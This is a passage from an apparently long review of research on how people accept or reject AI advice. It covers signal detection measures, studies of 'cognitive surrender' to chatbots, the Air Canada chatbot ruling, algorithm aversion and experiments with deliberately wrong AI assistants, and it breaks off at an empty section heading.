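Reviewer B is the only one whose acceptance depends on whether the advice is correct. A accepts almost all the advice and C rejects 70% of it, but each is equally likely to accept correct and incorrect advice. C may look like a careful critic of the AI, but gets 12 fewer answers right than A. The switch rate alone doesn't show which reviewers are selective, since B's is much closer to C's than to A's.

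Selectivity is easy to understand, but it depends partly on how willing a person is to accept advice in general. Someone who accepts nearly everything can't have a large gap between H and F. Signal detection theory, which studies how well people distinguish a signal from noise, separates this willingness from the ability to tell the two apart. Berger and colleagues apply it to advice by treating correct advice as the signal.

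The method uses a function called z, which converts a rate into a position on a bell curve. If a given share of the curve lies to the left of a point, z is the distance of that point from the middle, measured in standard deviations. A rate of 50% falls exactly in the middle, so its z is 0. A rate of 84% has a z of about 1, and a rate of 16% has a z of about −1. The two measures are:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

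c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The measure d′, pronounced "d prime", shows how well a person separates correct from incorrect advice. It is zero when the person accepts both at the same rate. The measure c shows the person's general tendency to accept or reject advice, and is negative if they tend to accept it and positive if they tend to reject it.

For B, z(0.6) is 0.25 and z(0.2) is −0.84. This gives a d′ of about 1.1 and a c of about 0.3, so B has some ability to recognise good advice and leans slightly towards rejecting advice. A hypothetical fourth reviewer who accepts 99% of correct advice and 89% of incorrect advice has a selectivity of only 10 points, but also a d′ of about 1.1. By this measure, the fourth reviewer recognises good advice as well as B does but is much more willing to accept advice of any kind.

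That conclusion depends on the theory's assumptions, including that the evidence a person perceives follows bell curves of equal width for correct and incorrect advice. Neither measure has a finite value when H or F is exactly 0% or 100%, so the table has no values for people who always or never switch. Selectivity can be calculated without these assumptions, so it is worth reporting alongside d′.

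### When accepting everything is the best policy

A selective reviewer doesn't necessarily make better decisions than someone who accepts all advice. Let q be the share of disagreements in which the AI is right. With two possible answers, a person finishes with the right answer either by accepting correct advice or by rejecting incorrect advice:

share of final answers right = qH + (1 − q)(1 − F)

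Suppose the person can't tell good advice from bad and therefore accepts both at the same rate, s. Putting s in place of H and F gives:

share of final answers right = (1 − q) + s(2q − 1)

If the AI is right in more than half of the disagreements, 2q − 1 is positive and every increase in s improves the result, so the best policy is to accept everything. If the AI is right in fewer than half, the best policy is to accept nothing. If it is right in exactly half, the acceptance rate makes no difference.

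In the invented example q is 0.6, so A and C would both do better by always switching. Unconditional acceptance is therefore rational when a person can't tell good advice from bad and the AI is right in most disagreements. Schemmer and colleagues likewise conclude that when the AI's errors follow no detectable pattern, people should always rely on it if it performs better on average than they do.

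The relevant figure is the AI's accuracy in disagreements, which can be much lower than its overall accuracy. In Berger and colleagues' data, the AI systems were right in 77% of all cases. About 34 of every 100 cases were disagreements, and the AI was right in about 21 of those, or roughly 62%. People who know only the overall accuracy will expect the AI to be right in more disagreements than it is.

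Even for a person with some ability to recognise good advice, rejecting advice selectively is better than accepting everything only if the person rejects more incorrect recommendations than correct ones. Reviewer B rejects 32 incorrect recommendations and 24 correct ones, and so gets eight more answers right than by accepting everything. But if the AI were right in 80 of the 100 disagreements and B accepted correct and incorrect recommendations at the same rates as before, B would get 64 answers right, while accepting everything would get 80. At those rates, B's selectivity helps only when the AI is right in fewer than two-thirds of disagreements.

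B could also improve by becoming less strict. Under the assumptions of signal detection theory, someone with B's ability would do best by accepting about 82% of correct advice and 43% of incorrect advice. B would then get about 72 answers right instead of 68, despite accepting more than twice as much incorrect advice as before. Reducing over-reliance is therefore a poor goal by itself, because people may achieve it by also rejecting correct advice.

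In an experiment by Lai and Tan, people should have accepted an AI's advice about hotel reviews more often. People trying to identify fake reviews without help were right 51% of the time, barely better than chance, while the AI was right 87% of the time. Guo and colleagues calculated that participants would have done better by always following the AI, under every form of advice they examined.

These calculations treat all mistakes as equally serious. A doctor may reasonably reject advice that is probably right if following it risks missing a cancer and rejecting it risks only an unnecessary biopsy. The threshold also changes when there are more than two possible answers. Accepting all of the AI's advice is then better than accepting none if the AI is right in more of the disagreements than the person is, even if it is right in fewer than half of them.

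Someone who accepts all advice without checking it may also fail to notice when the AI becomes less accurate, a risk the formula leaves out. If accepting everything is the best policy, the person's review adds nothing to accuracy, although an organisation may still want someone to be accountable for the decision.

### Why a high acceptance rate is not necessarily over-reliance

Guo and colleagues point out a contradiction in how researchers commonly interpret results. When a person working with an AI does worse than the AI alone, it seems the person should have relied on it more. Yet when researchers examine individual decisions, they often find that most of the losses came from accepting incorrect advice, which they call over-reliance.

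Guo and colleagues distinguish how often people accept advice from which advice they accept. They define a person's reliance level as the probability of choosing the AI's recommendation when it differs from the person's own. The appropriate level is that of a decision-maker who makes the best possible use of the available information. They define over-reliance as accepting advice more often than this decision-maker would, so a single mistaken acceptance does not establish it.

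Whether A's 90% switch rate is too high therefore depends on what a careful reviewer could have learned from the case files. If the files contained enough information to identify every error, the ideal rate would be 60% and A would accept too much. If they contained no useful information, the ideal rate would be 100% and A would accept too little.

We can also use the framework to count the right answers lost to each problem. Suppose the files did contain enough information for a perfect score. B accepts 44 recommendations and would have finished with 84 right answers if all 44 had been correct. B therefore loses 16 answers by accepting too few recommendations and another 16 by accepting some of the wrong ones. A loses 30 by accepting too many and 12 by choosing badly which ones to accept.

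Guo and colleagues applied this method to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, which used questions from an American law school admission test. They found that participants accepted more advice than was ideal, but that this excess lowered performance only slightly. Most of the lost performance came from accepting the wrong recommendations, so simply persuading participants to trust the AI less would not have helped much.

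The ideal score is hard to estimate when every case is different, because researchers can't observe how often the AI is right across identical cases. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate upper and lower limits. The comparison with always following the better of the person and the AI is simpler, and any study with initial answers and known correct answers can report it.

### Why the AI's error rate matters

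Experiments often include more AI errors than people would see in practice, because researchers need enough of them to study. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, the AI was designed to be wrong about four of the eight claims. Participants used 73% of its correct verdicts and 36% of its incorrect ones, so about a third of the verdicts they used were wrong.

If the AI had been wrong only 10% of the time and people had kept the same acceptance rates, about 5% of the verdicts they used would have been wrong. The first figure describes the experiment, so it would be a mistake to present it as a forecast for an ordinary fact-checking system.

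Recalculating the result for a realistic error rate solves only part of the problem, because people may behave differently when errors are rare. They might check less and accept a larger share of both the wrong and the correct advice. The most convincing test uses an error rate close to the real system's, though it requires many more cases.

### How inconsistently researchers measure reliance

Reviews of the field find little agreement on these choices. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) notes that researchers have not defined "appropriate reliance" well, although they often use it to mean agreeing with an AI when it is right and disagreeing when it is wrong. Schemmer and colleagues found that some researchers treat appropriate reliance as a goal that people either reach or miss, while others treat it as a matter of degree.

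Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments, selected from 729 search results, that measured whether people accept the right advice. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 over-reliance, 10 relative AI reliance, nine relative self-reliance and eight under-reliance. In 20 experiments people answered before seeing the advice, and in four they saw it from the start, with some experiments using both procedures. The review excluded experiments that reported only accuracy, agreement or switching, so the wider literature probably contains less information on this question.

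The experiments also classified the same behaviour in three different ways. Suppose a person and an AI both give the same wrong answer, and the person keeps it. Ten studies counted this as over-reliance, which Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view. Ten others used Schemmer and colleagues' approach, which excludes the case because the person and the AI agreed from the start, so researchers can't tell whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgement. The remaining two studies focused on whether technology dominates its users. In that classification, a person who corrects a mistake by accepting good advice shows "beneficial over-reliance", although most researchers would call this a success.

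Studies may calculate the same term differently. Raees and Papangelis define over-reliance as the number of correct answers that people abandoned for incorrect advice, divided by all disagreements. For Reviewer A, that is 36/100, or 36%. Dividing by only the disagreements in which the AI was wrong gives 36/40, or 90%. Readers should check the denominator before comparing two studies. Raees and Papangelis's appendix also swaps the numerator and denominator in the formula for weight on advice, so the car buyer who moved halfway would score 2 instead of 0.5.

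Labels for attitudes also vary. In the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) reprints the fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues but calls its trust questionnaire a measure of "subjective reliance". A reader of both versions could mistake one result for two, or think that Sun's version measured behaviour.

The participants and systems limit comparisons further. Twenty of the 22 experiments used people without relevant expertise, and seven simulated the AI. Most measures assume that each question has a known correct answer and that people either accept or reject the advice. Raees and Papangelis warn that these assumptions suit generative AI poorly. A person can use half of a chatbot's answer, rewrite it, or argue until the chatbot changes its recommendation, and a switch rate doesn't measure any of these responses.

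## How often people accept advice that is wrong

Two large studies from 2026 seem to disagree about how readily people accept an AI's mistakes, in large part because the researchers counted different cases. In one, people whose answer differed from the AI's usually kept their own, even when the AI was right. In the other, people who asked a chatbot for help usually adopted its answer, even when it was wrong. In both studies, people followed correct advice only a little more often than wrong advice.

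### When people already have an answer

Berger and colleagues reanalysed ten datasets from earlier experiments, with 41,809 decisions by 1,229 people. In four of the datasets, doctors diagnosed skin lesions or bowel growths. In the other six, members of the public judged whether hotel reviews were fake, whether videos were deepfakes, whether news headlines were true, whether offenders would be arrested again, and whether beer and book reviews were positive.

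When people disagreed with the AI and it was right, they adopted its answer 34% of the time. When it was wrong, they kept their own answer 80% of the time, so they accepted about 20% of the wrong advice. Their selectivity, the difference between these two acceptance rates, was 14 percentage points. In signal detection theory, this corresponds to a d′ of about 0.4 and a c of about 0.6, so people were poor at telling good advice from bad and tended to reject both.

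Because of this caution, people got fewer answers right than if they had followed the AI every time. Of the roughly 34 disagreements in every 100 cases, the AI was right in 21 and wrong in 13. People ended up with the right answer in 34% of the 21 and 80% of the 13, which is between 17 and 18 in all, or about 52% of the disagreements. If they had always switched to the AI's answer, they would have been right in 21, or roughly 62%. If they had never switched, they would have been right in 13, or 38%, so the advice still helped.

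This calculation is rough. It uses rounded figures pooled across very different tasks and treats every decision as a choice between two options, which doesn't quite fit some of them. The doctors who looked for growths could also answer "uncertain", which the researchers counted as a wrong diagnosis. In the experiment on headlines, the adviser was ChatGPT 3.5, which was unsure about 65% of the true headlines. The researchers counted those replies as wrong too, although people can hardly accept or reject "unsure" as advice. In four of the ten datasets, different people made the decisions with and without advice, so the researchers had to infer how often people switched.

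People were so poor at recognising good advice that they could not have done much better than always switching. Under the assumptions of signal detection theory, someone with a d′ of 0.4 would do best in these disagreements by accepting about 91% of the right advice and 82% of the wrong advice, which would make them right about 63% of the time. They would look gullible, but would get more answers right than the cautious people in the data.

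The remedy, however, depends on the task. People who could barely tell fake hotel reviews from real ones should have taken more of the AI's advice. People who judged book reviews were right 88% of the time without help, compared with 84% for the AI, and accepted advice about as readily as they rejected it. They could have improved only by getting better at spotting when the AI was right. Less accurate people had more to gain from advice, but Berger and colleagues found no systematic difference between them and more accurate people in how readily they took it.

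The AI systems in these experiments are now old. The one that detected fake hotel reviews was a simple program that classified each review by the words in it. A more accurate adviser would be right in a larger share of disagreements, so people who still rejected two-thirds of its correct answers would lose more accuracy.

### Letting a second person settle disagreements

If people are bad at judging AI advice, an organisation can use a procedure that doesn't require them to judge it. Berger and colleagues propose one called a hybrid confirmation tree, in which a person and an AI assess each case independently. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides, also without the AI's advice. The people involved still need to be good at the task itself.

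The researchers simulated the procedure by combining the AI's answer with the answers that every possible pair of people had given without AI advice. In all ten datasets, the procedure was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, with a pooled gain of 4.45 points. In four of the datasets, though, the range of plausible values for the gain included zero. Nobody actually served as a tie-breaker, and people might judge a case differently if they knew that a colleague and an AI had disagreed about it.

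When the AI was right in a disagreement, the second person sided with it 71% of the time. People who received its advice had adopted it about half as often. When the AI was wrong, the second person rejected its answer only 47% of the time, probably because cases an AI gets wrong are often hard for people too.

These rates imply that the second person settled about 62% of disagreements correctly, the same share as always siding with the AI. On average, an organisation could have achieved about the same accuracy without paying a second person, by using the AI's answer in every disagreement. But in datasets where people with advice already outperformed the AI, the tie-breaking procedure increased their lead. The procedure also ensures that a human has approved every final decision, which matters when the law or an employer requires someone to be accountable.

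The procedure needed a second person in 20% of cases when experienced doctors examined bowel growths and in 49% of cases when people looked for fake hotel reviews. It also let more of the AI's errors through. When the AI was wrong, the procedure was about 12 points less accurate than giving people advice. It was still more accurate overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases, and in those the procedure was about 10 points more accurate. An organisation that worries mainly about rare but serious AI errors might reasonably prefer the cautious people who get advice.

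The procedure also depends on the tie-breaker's skill. Berger and colleagues compared it with 16 versions of AI advice that included explanations or information about the AI's accuracy, and it did worse than three of them. All three involved the hotel reviews, where a tie-breaker did little better than chance. The researchers suggest reserving the role for the best people. When a tie-breaker came from the most accurate third of participants, the least accurate third gained 17 points compared with receiving AI advice. Much of that gain must come from better judges deciding the difficult cases.

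### When people ask a chatbot

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, report three experiments in which 1,372 people could choose whether to consult a chatbot while answering seven questions. The questions were adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

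The chatbot was ChatGPT, running GPT-4o. Participants could discuss anything with it but didn't know that hidden instructions controlled its answer to the puzzle they were solving. It randomly gave either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, each with a short explanation. Because the researchers planted the errors, the experiments measure how people respond to a chatbot's mistakes, but they can't show how often chatbots make them.

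In the first experiment, 238 people had access to the chatbot and 121 did not. People with access consulted it on slightly more than half of the questions. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People without access answered 45.8% of the questions correctly. People with access answered 71.0% correctly where the chatbot was set to be right and 31.5% where it was set to be wrong. Those two figures include questions on which they never opened the chat.

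Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender", meaning the adoption of an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person delegates part of a task but keeps thinking about it. Psychologists often divide thinking into a fast, intuitive "System 1" and a slow, deliberate "System 2". Shaw and Nave's broader theory proposes AI as a "System 3" that operates outside the brain and can replace either.

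The experiments do not show directly how closely people scrutinized the chatbot's answers. When people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed its answer 73.2% of the time across the three experiments, which Shaw and Nave classed as surrendering. They overrode it and answered correctly 19.7% of the time, which Shaw and Nave classed as offloading. In the remaining 7.1% of cases, they rejected the chatbot's answer but gave another wrong one. Someone who worked through the puzzle and made the usual mistake therefore counts as having surrendered.

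People consulted the chatbot and followed its answer on about 42% of the questions it was set to get wrong. News coverage has made this result sound broader than it is. *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that people accepted wrong AI answers 80% of the time, but that figure covers only the questions on which they chose to open the chat.

People with access to an unreliable chatbot answered about 51% of the questions correctly overall, compared with 46% for those without it, because the chatbot was right about half the time. It made people less accurate only on the questions it got wrong. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on “Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial”* (2026), Nave said that when the AI is right, "it makes sense to surrender to it".

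Confidence rose more than accuracy did. People with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77.0% on average, compared with 65.3% for people without it, and those who received more wrong answers were not significantly less confident. In the third experiment, participants rated each answer separately and were about as confident when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right, so those who accepted a wrong answer had little sense that they needed to check it.

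### Who resisted the chatbot

In the second experiment, 170 of 485 participants opened the chat once or never, and their accuracy did not significantly depend on whether the chatbot was set to be right or wrong. Among participants who used it more and had no time limit, accuracy was 80.0% when the chatbot was right and 20.4% when it was wrong. People who don't consult an AI are protected from its errors but also miss its right answers.

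Trust was the most consistent predictor of who followed wrong answers. People who said they trusted AI more consulted the chatbot more often and followed more of its mistakes. They rated their trust after answering the questions, so the experience may have influenced the rating. In the first experiment, people who did better on a short reasoning test followed fewer wrong answers, while people who enjoy effortful thinking consulted the chatbot less. In the second experiment, neither trait predicted whether people followed the chatbot's advice, but both were associated with more resistance to that advice when Shaw and Nave pooled all the data.

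The second experiment also gave some people only 30 seconds for each question. With the chatbot available, they answered 38.9% correctly, compared with 51.9% for people who had no limit, partly because the researchers scored unanswered questions as wrong. There was no reliable evidence that the time limit changed how well people distinguished the chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones, but even people without a limit were hardly selective, following 80.3% of the right answers and 74.6% of the wrong ones.

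### Whether money and feedback made people more selective

In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some of the 450 participants 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and told them immediately whether each answer was right. When these participants consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they overrode it 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for participants who received neither money nor feedback. They also followed slightly more of its right answers (92.2% versus 87.6%). The gap between how often participants followed right and wrong answers was therefore about 34 percentage points with money and feedback, compared with about 8 without them.

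Money and feedback may have encouraged people to check the chatbot, as Shaw and Nave conclude, but the participants who received them also became much better at solving the puzzles without it. On the one question that each participant answered with no chatbot available, those with money and feedback were right 64.2% of the time, compared with 42.4% for the others. People who can solve a puzzle themselves will agree with a right answer and reject a wrong one more often, even if they have become no better at judging advice.

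Berger and colleagues' method for experiments without initial answers can roughly separate the two explanations. In the first experiment, people answered 54.2% of the questions wrongly without the chatbot and 29.0% wrongly when it was available and right. Correct advice therefore removed 25.2 of a possible 54.2 percentage points of error, which gives an estimated acceptance rate of 46%. The same method works for wrong advice if we assume that everyone who made a mistake without help gave the tempting answer.

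| Group | Right without the chatbot | Right when the chatbot was right | Right when the chatbot was wrong | Right advice accepted (estimate) | Wrong advice accepted (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 46% | 31% |
| Third experiment, no money or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 45% | 28% |
| Third experiment, money and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 47% | 29% |

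On these estimates, money and feedback hardly changed how often people accepted either kind of advice, so the improvement may have come mostly from people solving more of the puzzles themselves. Even with money and feedback, the chatbot's errors lowered people's accuracy from 64.2% to 45.5%. The estimates for the third experiment are especially uncertain because they rely on one question per person to measure accuracy without the chatbot. Shaw and Nave also introduced money and feedback together, so the experiment can't show which mattered. Feedback could have both encouraged people to think and taught them that this chatbot made mistakes.

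### Why one group kept its answers and the other followed

Part of the difference between the two studies arises because their rates cover different cases. Berger and colleagues counted only cases in which the person and the AI disagreed, while Shaw and Nave counted every question on which someone consulted the chatbot. Shaw and Nave's participants gave no answer beforehand, so the 80% figure includes people who would have made the same mistake anyway. There were probably many such people, because the chatbot's wrong answer was the one that most readily comes to mind.

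The table compares the rates and also includes *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, in which the AI was right in 75% of trials. Participants in that study overrode the AI's advice in 30.5% of all trials, and about two-thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice.

| Study | Cases counted | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berger and colleagues | The person and the AI disagreed | 34% | 20% | 14 points |
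| Shaw and Nave, first experiment | The person opened the chat | 93% | 80% | 13 points |
| Shaw and Nave, first experiment (estimate) | The person would otherwise have answered differently, whether or not they opened the chat | 46% | 31% | 15 points |
| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* | All trials | 72% | 61% | 11 points |

The second and fourth rows include cases in which people would have given the AI's answer anyway, so their differences do not strictly measure selectivity. The table does not show that people are four times as likely to accept wrong advice from a chatbot as from other systems. The third row is the closest match to the first, and there the gap is much narrower, at 31% and 20%. But it averages over people who ignored the chatbot, so the rate among those who consulted it must have been higher. Some of the contrast is therefore real, and the experiments differed in at least four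 ways that could explain it.

In several of Berger and colleagues' datasets, people answered before they saw the advice and may have become attached to their answers, whereas Shaw and Nave's participants had no earlier answer to defend. This can't be the whole explanation, because Berger and colleagues report that people were slow to adopt correct advice in all ten datasets, including those in which nobody answered before seeing it.

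The people who opened Shaw and Nave's chat had also chosen to ask for help. Someone who asks is likely to be unsure of the answer, to trust the AI or to want to save effort, and any of these would make them more willing to accept its advice. Most of the other experiments showed people the advice whether they wanted it or not.

The kind of problem also matters. A doctor looking at a skin lesion has her own impression, which may conflict with the AI's diagnosis. In Shaw and Nave's puzzles, the wrong advice matched most people's first impression, so it didn't seem odd. But anyone could have checked the chatbot's answer with simple arithmetic, whereas a doctor can't confirm a diagnosis by looking harder at a photograph. On the rough estimates, people were about as selective about the puzzles as the people in Berger and colleagues' data, although we might expect them to be much more selective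 when the answer is so easy to check.

Finally, the chatbot gave reasons. Most of the advisers in the older experiments showed only a label or a probability, so people who disagreed had no argument to consider. A chatbot can also respond to objections. In the first experiment of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, for instance, the researchers instructed an AI to address people's questions and concerns directly while it tried to persuade them.

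Neither study varied these four features one at a time, so we don't know how much each contributed. An experiment could quite easily vary just one of them, for example by giving everyone the same puzzles and asking only half of them to answer before they open the chat.

People can be more selective than this. In the fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues, the rate at which people used the AI's verdicts was 37 points higher when the verdicts were correct than when they were incorrect. This gap is much larger than the comparable figures in the table, although it includes cases in which people may have agreed with the AI from the start.

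### When an organisation's own chatbot invents facts

Unlike someone solving puzzles in an experiment, a person who asks an airline's chatbot about refunds has a practical goal and may assume that the airline has checked what the chatbot tells people. In the 2024 case *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's misleading information, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate entity.

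*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on how people respond when AI advisors backed by organisations "hallucinate", or produce plausible but false information. It finds very few direct studies of real organisations' chatbots. Most of the evidence comes from related tasks, such as searching for a product, answering quiz questions or making a diagnosis with a general-purpose model.

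The review distinguishes reliance from scepticism, which is recognising that an answer may be wrong or need checking, and from verification, which is comparing the answer with another source. Researchers often confuse both with reliance. A customer may suspect that an answer is wrong but use it anyway because she is in a hurry. She may also check it and miss the error, or reject it without finding anything wrong. Researchers can't distinguish these cases if they record only her final decision.

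Most experiments record little beyond whether people follow the AI's advice. All 18 studies that Blanchard and colleagues list examined reliance, but only six examined verification and two examined scepticism. When an intervention changes people's decisions, researchers therefore usually have to guess whether it made people more suspicious, led them to check more or made them less willing to use the AI. The same gap makes cognitive surrender hard to identify, since people may follow an answer whether they checked it badly or didn't check it at all.

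The few experiments that looked more closely suggest that doubt often fails to change what people do. Liu and colleagues planted plausible falsehoods in a language model's replies and recorded how 77 people worked with it. Some of those who relied on it most hesitated over the false information but then accepted it. They also tended to copy whole paragraphs and to start without reading the task properly. Spearing and colleagues gave people reasons to distrust AI as a source. This lowered people's general trust in AI, but specific pieces of AI-generated misinformation influenced their reasoning about as much as before.

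General warnings also appear to do little. In a trial by Kıyak and colleagues, the notice that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how often medical students took its diagnostic advice. Such a notice applies equally to every answer, so it doesn't help readers decide which ones to check. Blanchard and colleagues consider telling people where a particular system tends to fail more promising, although they found limited evidence for this.

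People can make a wrong decision with a chatbot's help without having accepted wrong advice. Bean and colleagues asked 1,298 members of the public to work out what was wrong in ten medical scenarios. The language models, from 2024, identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases when tested alone. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and did no better than people using their usual sources. Blanchard and colleagues take this as a sign that the problem can lie in the exchange between person and model. For instance, someone may leave out an important symptom or overlook the right suggestion among several.

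It is unknown whether a company's name on a chatbot makes people check its answers less. Marketing could have that effect, because customers who are told that an assistant is reliable may assume that someone has already verified its answers. The studies in the review also did not compare different kinds of content, so there is no direct evidence that people take more care over a refund policy or a drug dose than over a restaurant recommendation. To find out, researchers would need to plant several kinds of errors in an organisation's chatbot and record separately whether people doubted each answer, whether they checked it and what they did.

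## Whether acceptance follows the adviser's record and stated confidence

Someone who can't tell whether a particular answer is right can still consider how reliable its source has been. People adjust how much they rely on an AI based on its record, but mainly when they find out which of its answers were correct. Without that information, they tend to go by how often the AI agrees with them and how well argued its answers are, neither of which reliably shows accuracy.

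### Algorithms that people have seen make mistakes

The best-known evidence comes from five forecasting experiments in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In the first, 361 people acted as university admissions officers. They read real applicants' files and predicted the class percentile each person had achieved on a business degree. A statistical model made predictions from the same data. Before the main task, some participants made 15 forecasts and learned the true results, some saw the model's forecasts and the results, some did both, and some did neither. They then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine a bonus of up to $10.

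The model's forecasts were wrong by 23 percentiles on average, compared with 27 for people's own. In two later experiments, about airline passenger numbers, people's errors were almost twice as large as the model's. Yet in all four experiments that tested it, participants who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose the model than those who had not. This was true even of the 83% of participants shown both sets of forecasts who saw the model do better than the human, although in one experiment the difference was not significant. Seeing a human's larger errors did not make people significantly less likely to choose the human.

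Participants' confidence followed a similar pattern. In the first experiment, people who had not seen the model's forecasts rated their confidence in the model at 3.0 to 3.2 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.5 to 2.6 among those who had. Confidence in the human forecasts stayed between 2.5 and 2.7 whatever people had seen. Most people who were equally confident in both chose the human. Pride in their own judgement can't fully explain this, because Dietvorst and colleagues found the same effect when participants chose between the model's forecasts and a stranger's.

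Some of the lost confidence may have been reasonable, because the researchers had described the model as sophisticated and people may not have expected it to miss by 23 percentiles. Their mistake was judging the model against perfection when the alternative was a worse forecaster. Participants also made a single choice that covered all the forecasts to come, so the experiments show when people reject a system but not whether they can pick out its bad recommendations.

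In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) ran large randomised experiments on how laypeople respond to the accuracy they are told a model has before they use it and the accuracy they observe in use. They measured how often people changed their predictions to match the model's and how much people said they trusted it. Stated and observed accuracy both affected trust, and the effect of stated accuracy could change depending on what people then observed.

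*How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) found that familiar analogies could make a system's stated accuracy easier to understand, but that this did not necessarily improve how people relied on the system. One likely reason is that people can't tell from an overall accuracy figure which recommendations are wrong.

### An assistant that is always wrong

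The advisers in these older experiments were statistical models that only gave predictions. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* reports four experiments by Jones, Wong and colleagues with advisers that can argue. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, such as whether a billiard ball or the Earth shrunk to the same size is smoother. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers.

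The researchers told the adviser which answer to defend. Depending on the group, it was right about all, half or none of the first four questions. On the fifth question it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers mainly measured how often participants switched to its answer.

In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after every conversation. On the fifth question, which they felt unsure about, they switched 95% of the time if the assistant had always been right and 61% if it had always been wrong. The second experiment repeated this with 128 students who received no feedback, and the assistant's record made no difference.

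The third experiment, with 420 students, was a harder test of the assistant's influence. The fifth question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the assistant always defended a wrong answer. The researchers also randomly assigned feedback. Students who received it followed the previously reliable assistant 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, which was not a significant difference.

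The table shows how often participants in each experiment switched to the adviser's answer on the fifth question.

| Experiment | Adviser | Feedback | Always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (unsure participants) | AI conversation | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Second (unsure participants) | AI conversation | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Third (confident and correct participants) | AI conversation | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
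| Third | AI conversation | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| Third | One-line AI hint | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| Third | One-line AI hint | No | 19% | – | 16% |
| Fourth (confident participants, right or wrong) | AI conversation | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| Fourth | Human conversation | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

Every switch in the third experiment meant giving up a correct answer, so the 67% figure doesn't show that feedback helped. Feedback confirming that the assistant had been right made people more likely to accept its one mistake. They had reason to trust it, because feedback had also shown them that two of their own four confident answers were wrong, while the assistant had been right every time. People can therefore follow an adviser's record closely and still be unable to tell its good advice from its bad.

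People also gave too little weight to a bad record. When a question has two possible answers, an adviser that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because the other answer must be correct. Yet 61% of the unsure students switched to the unreliable assistant's answer, well above the roughly 40% that the researchers expected from chance. The record covered only four questions, though, so students may have doubted that the pattern would continue.

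Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in these assistants starts high and then falls rather than builds. In the fourth experiment, people who disagreed with the AI on the first question, before it had any record, switched to its answer 83% of the time. In the second experiment, acceptance without feedback did not change systematically from one conversation to the next.

Their own data suggest that people can gain trust too. In the third experiment, acceptance was much higher with feedback on a reliable assistant (67% compared with 38%). In the fourth, acceptance rose from 74% on the first question to 90% on the last when the researchers compared questions on which the AI was equally likely to be right. That analysis was exploratory, and a version that used more of the data fell just short of statistical significance. High initial trust makes gains from a good record hard to detect because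 acceptance has little room to rise.

### Human advisers and bare hints

In the fourth experiment, 263 of the American adults recruited online received advice from either GPT-5 or another participant, and all of them received feedback. Their final answers matched the AI's advice 83% of the time and the human's 65% of the time, although these figures include questions on which the participant and adviser had agreed from the start.

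A perfect record helped the AI much more than it helped the human advisers. People noticed when a human adviser had been right more often, but did not rate that adviser as more reliable. Poor arguments by the human advisers may explain this. They had to defend an answer they hadn't chosen about half the time, and when defending the truth, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI. Because the comparison is between a well-informed AI and amateurs, it doesn't show how people would treat a doctor or an accountant.

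As in 2015, mistakes seem to have reduced the machine's influence more than the person's. But this time the machine was much more persuasive to begin with, so an AI that had been wrong half the time still persuaded about as many people (55%) as a human who had always been right (51%).

The third experiment also tested whether conversation helps people judge an adviser. Half of the participants saw only a one-line message that named an answer. These messages persuaded people less often than conversations did (17% compared with 42%), but there was no significant difference in how much a good record helped. People may simply learn whether the AI's answer is a useful signal, and conversation may separately make that answer more persuasive.

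Conversation helped people recognise wrong answers. Among participants without feedback who disagreed with the assistant on the first four questions, 81% switched when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. With hints, right answers had no such advantage (25% switched when the hint was right and 32% when it was wrong). The ability to recognise wrong answers depended on starting with a firm opinion. Jones and colleagues pooled their experiments and estimated that right answers were about 17 percentage points more persuasive than wrong ones for people who were 90% confident, but only about one point more persuasive for people who were 50% confident, as people who ask an AI for help often are.

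Even people who resisted the assistant's wrong answers followed it on the fifth question about as often as people whose assistant had been right throughout. The researchers suggest that those who resisted were sure enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

### When the truth arrives late or never

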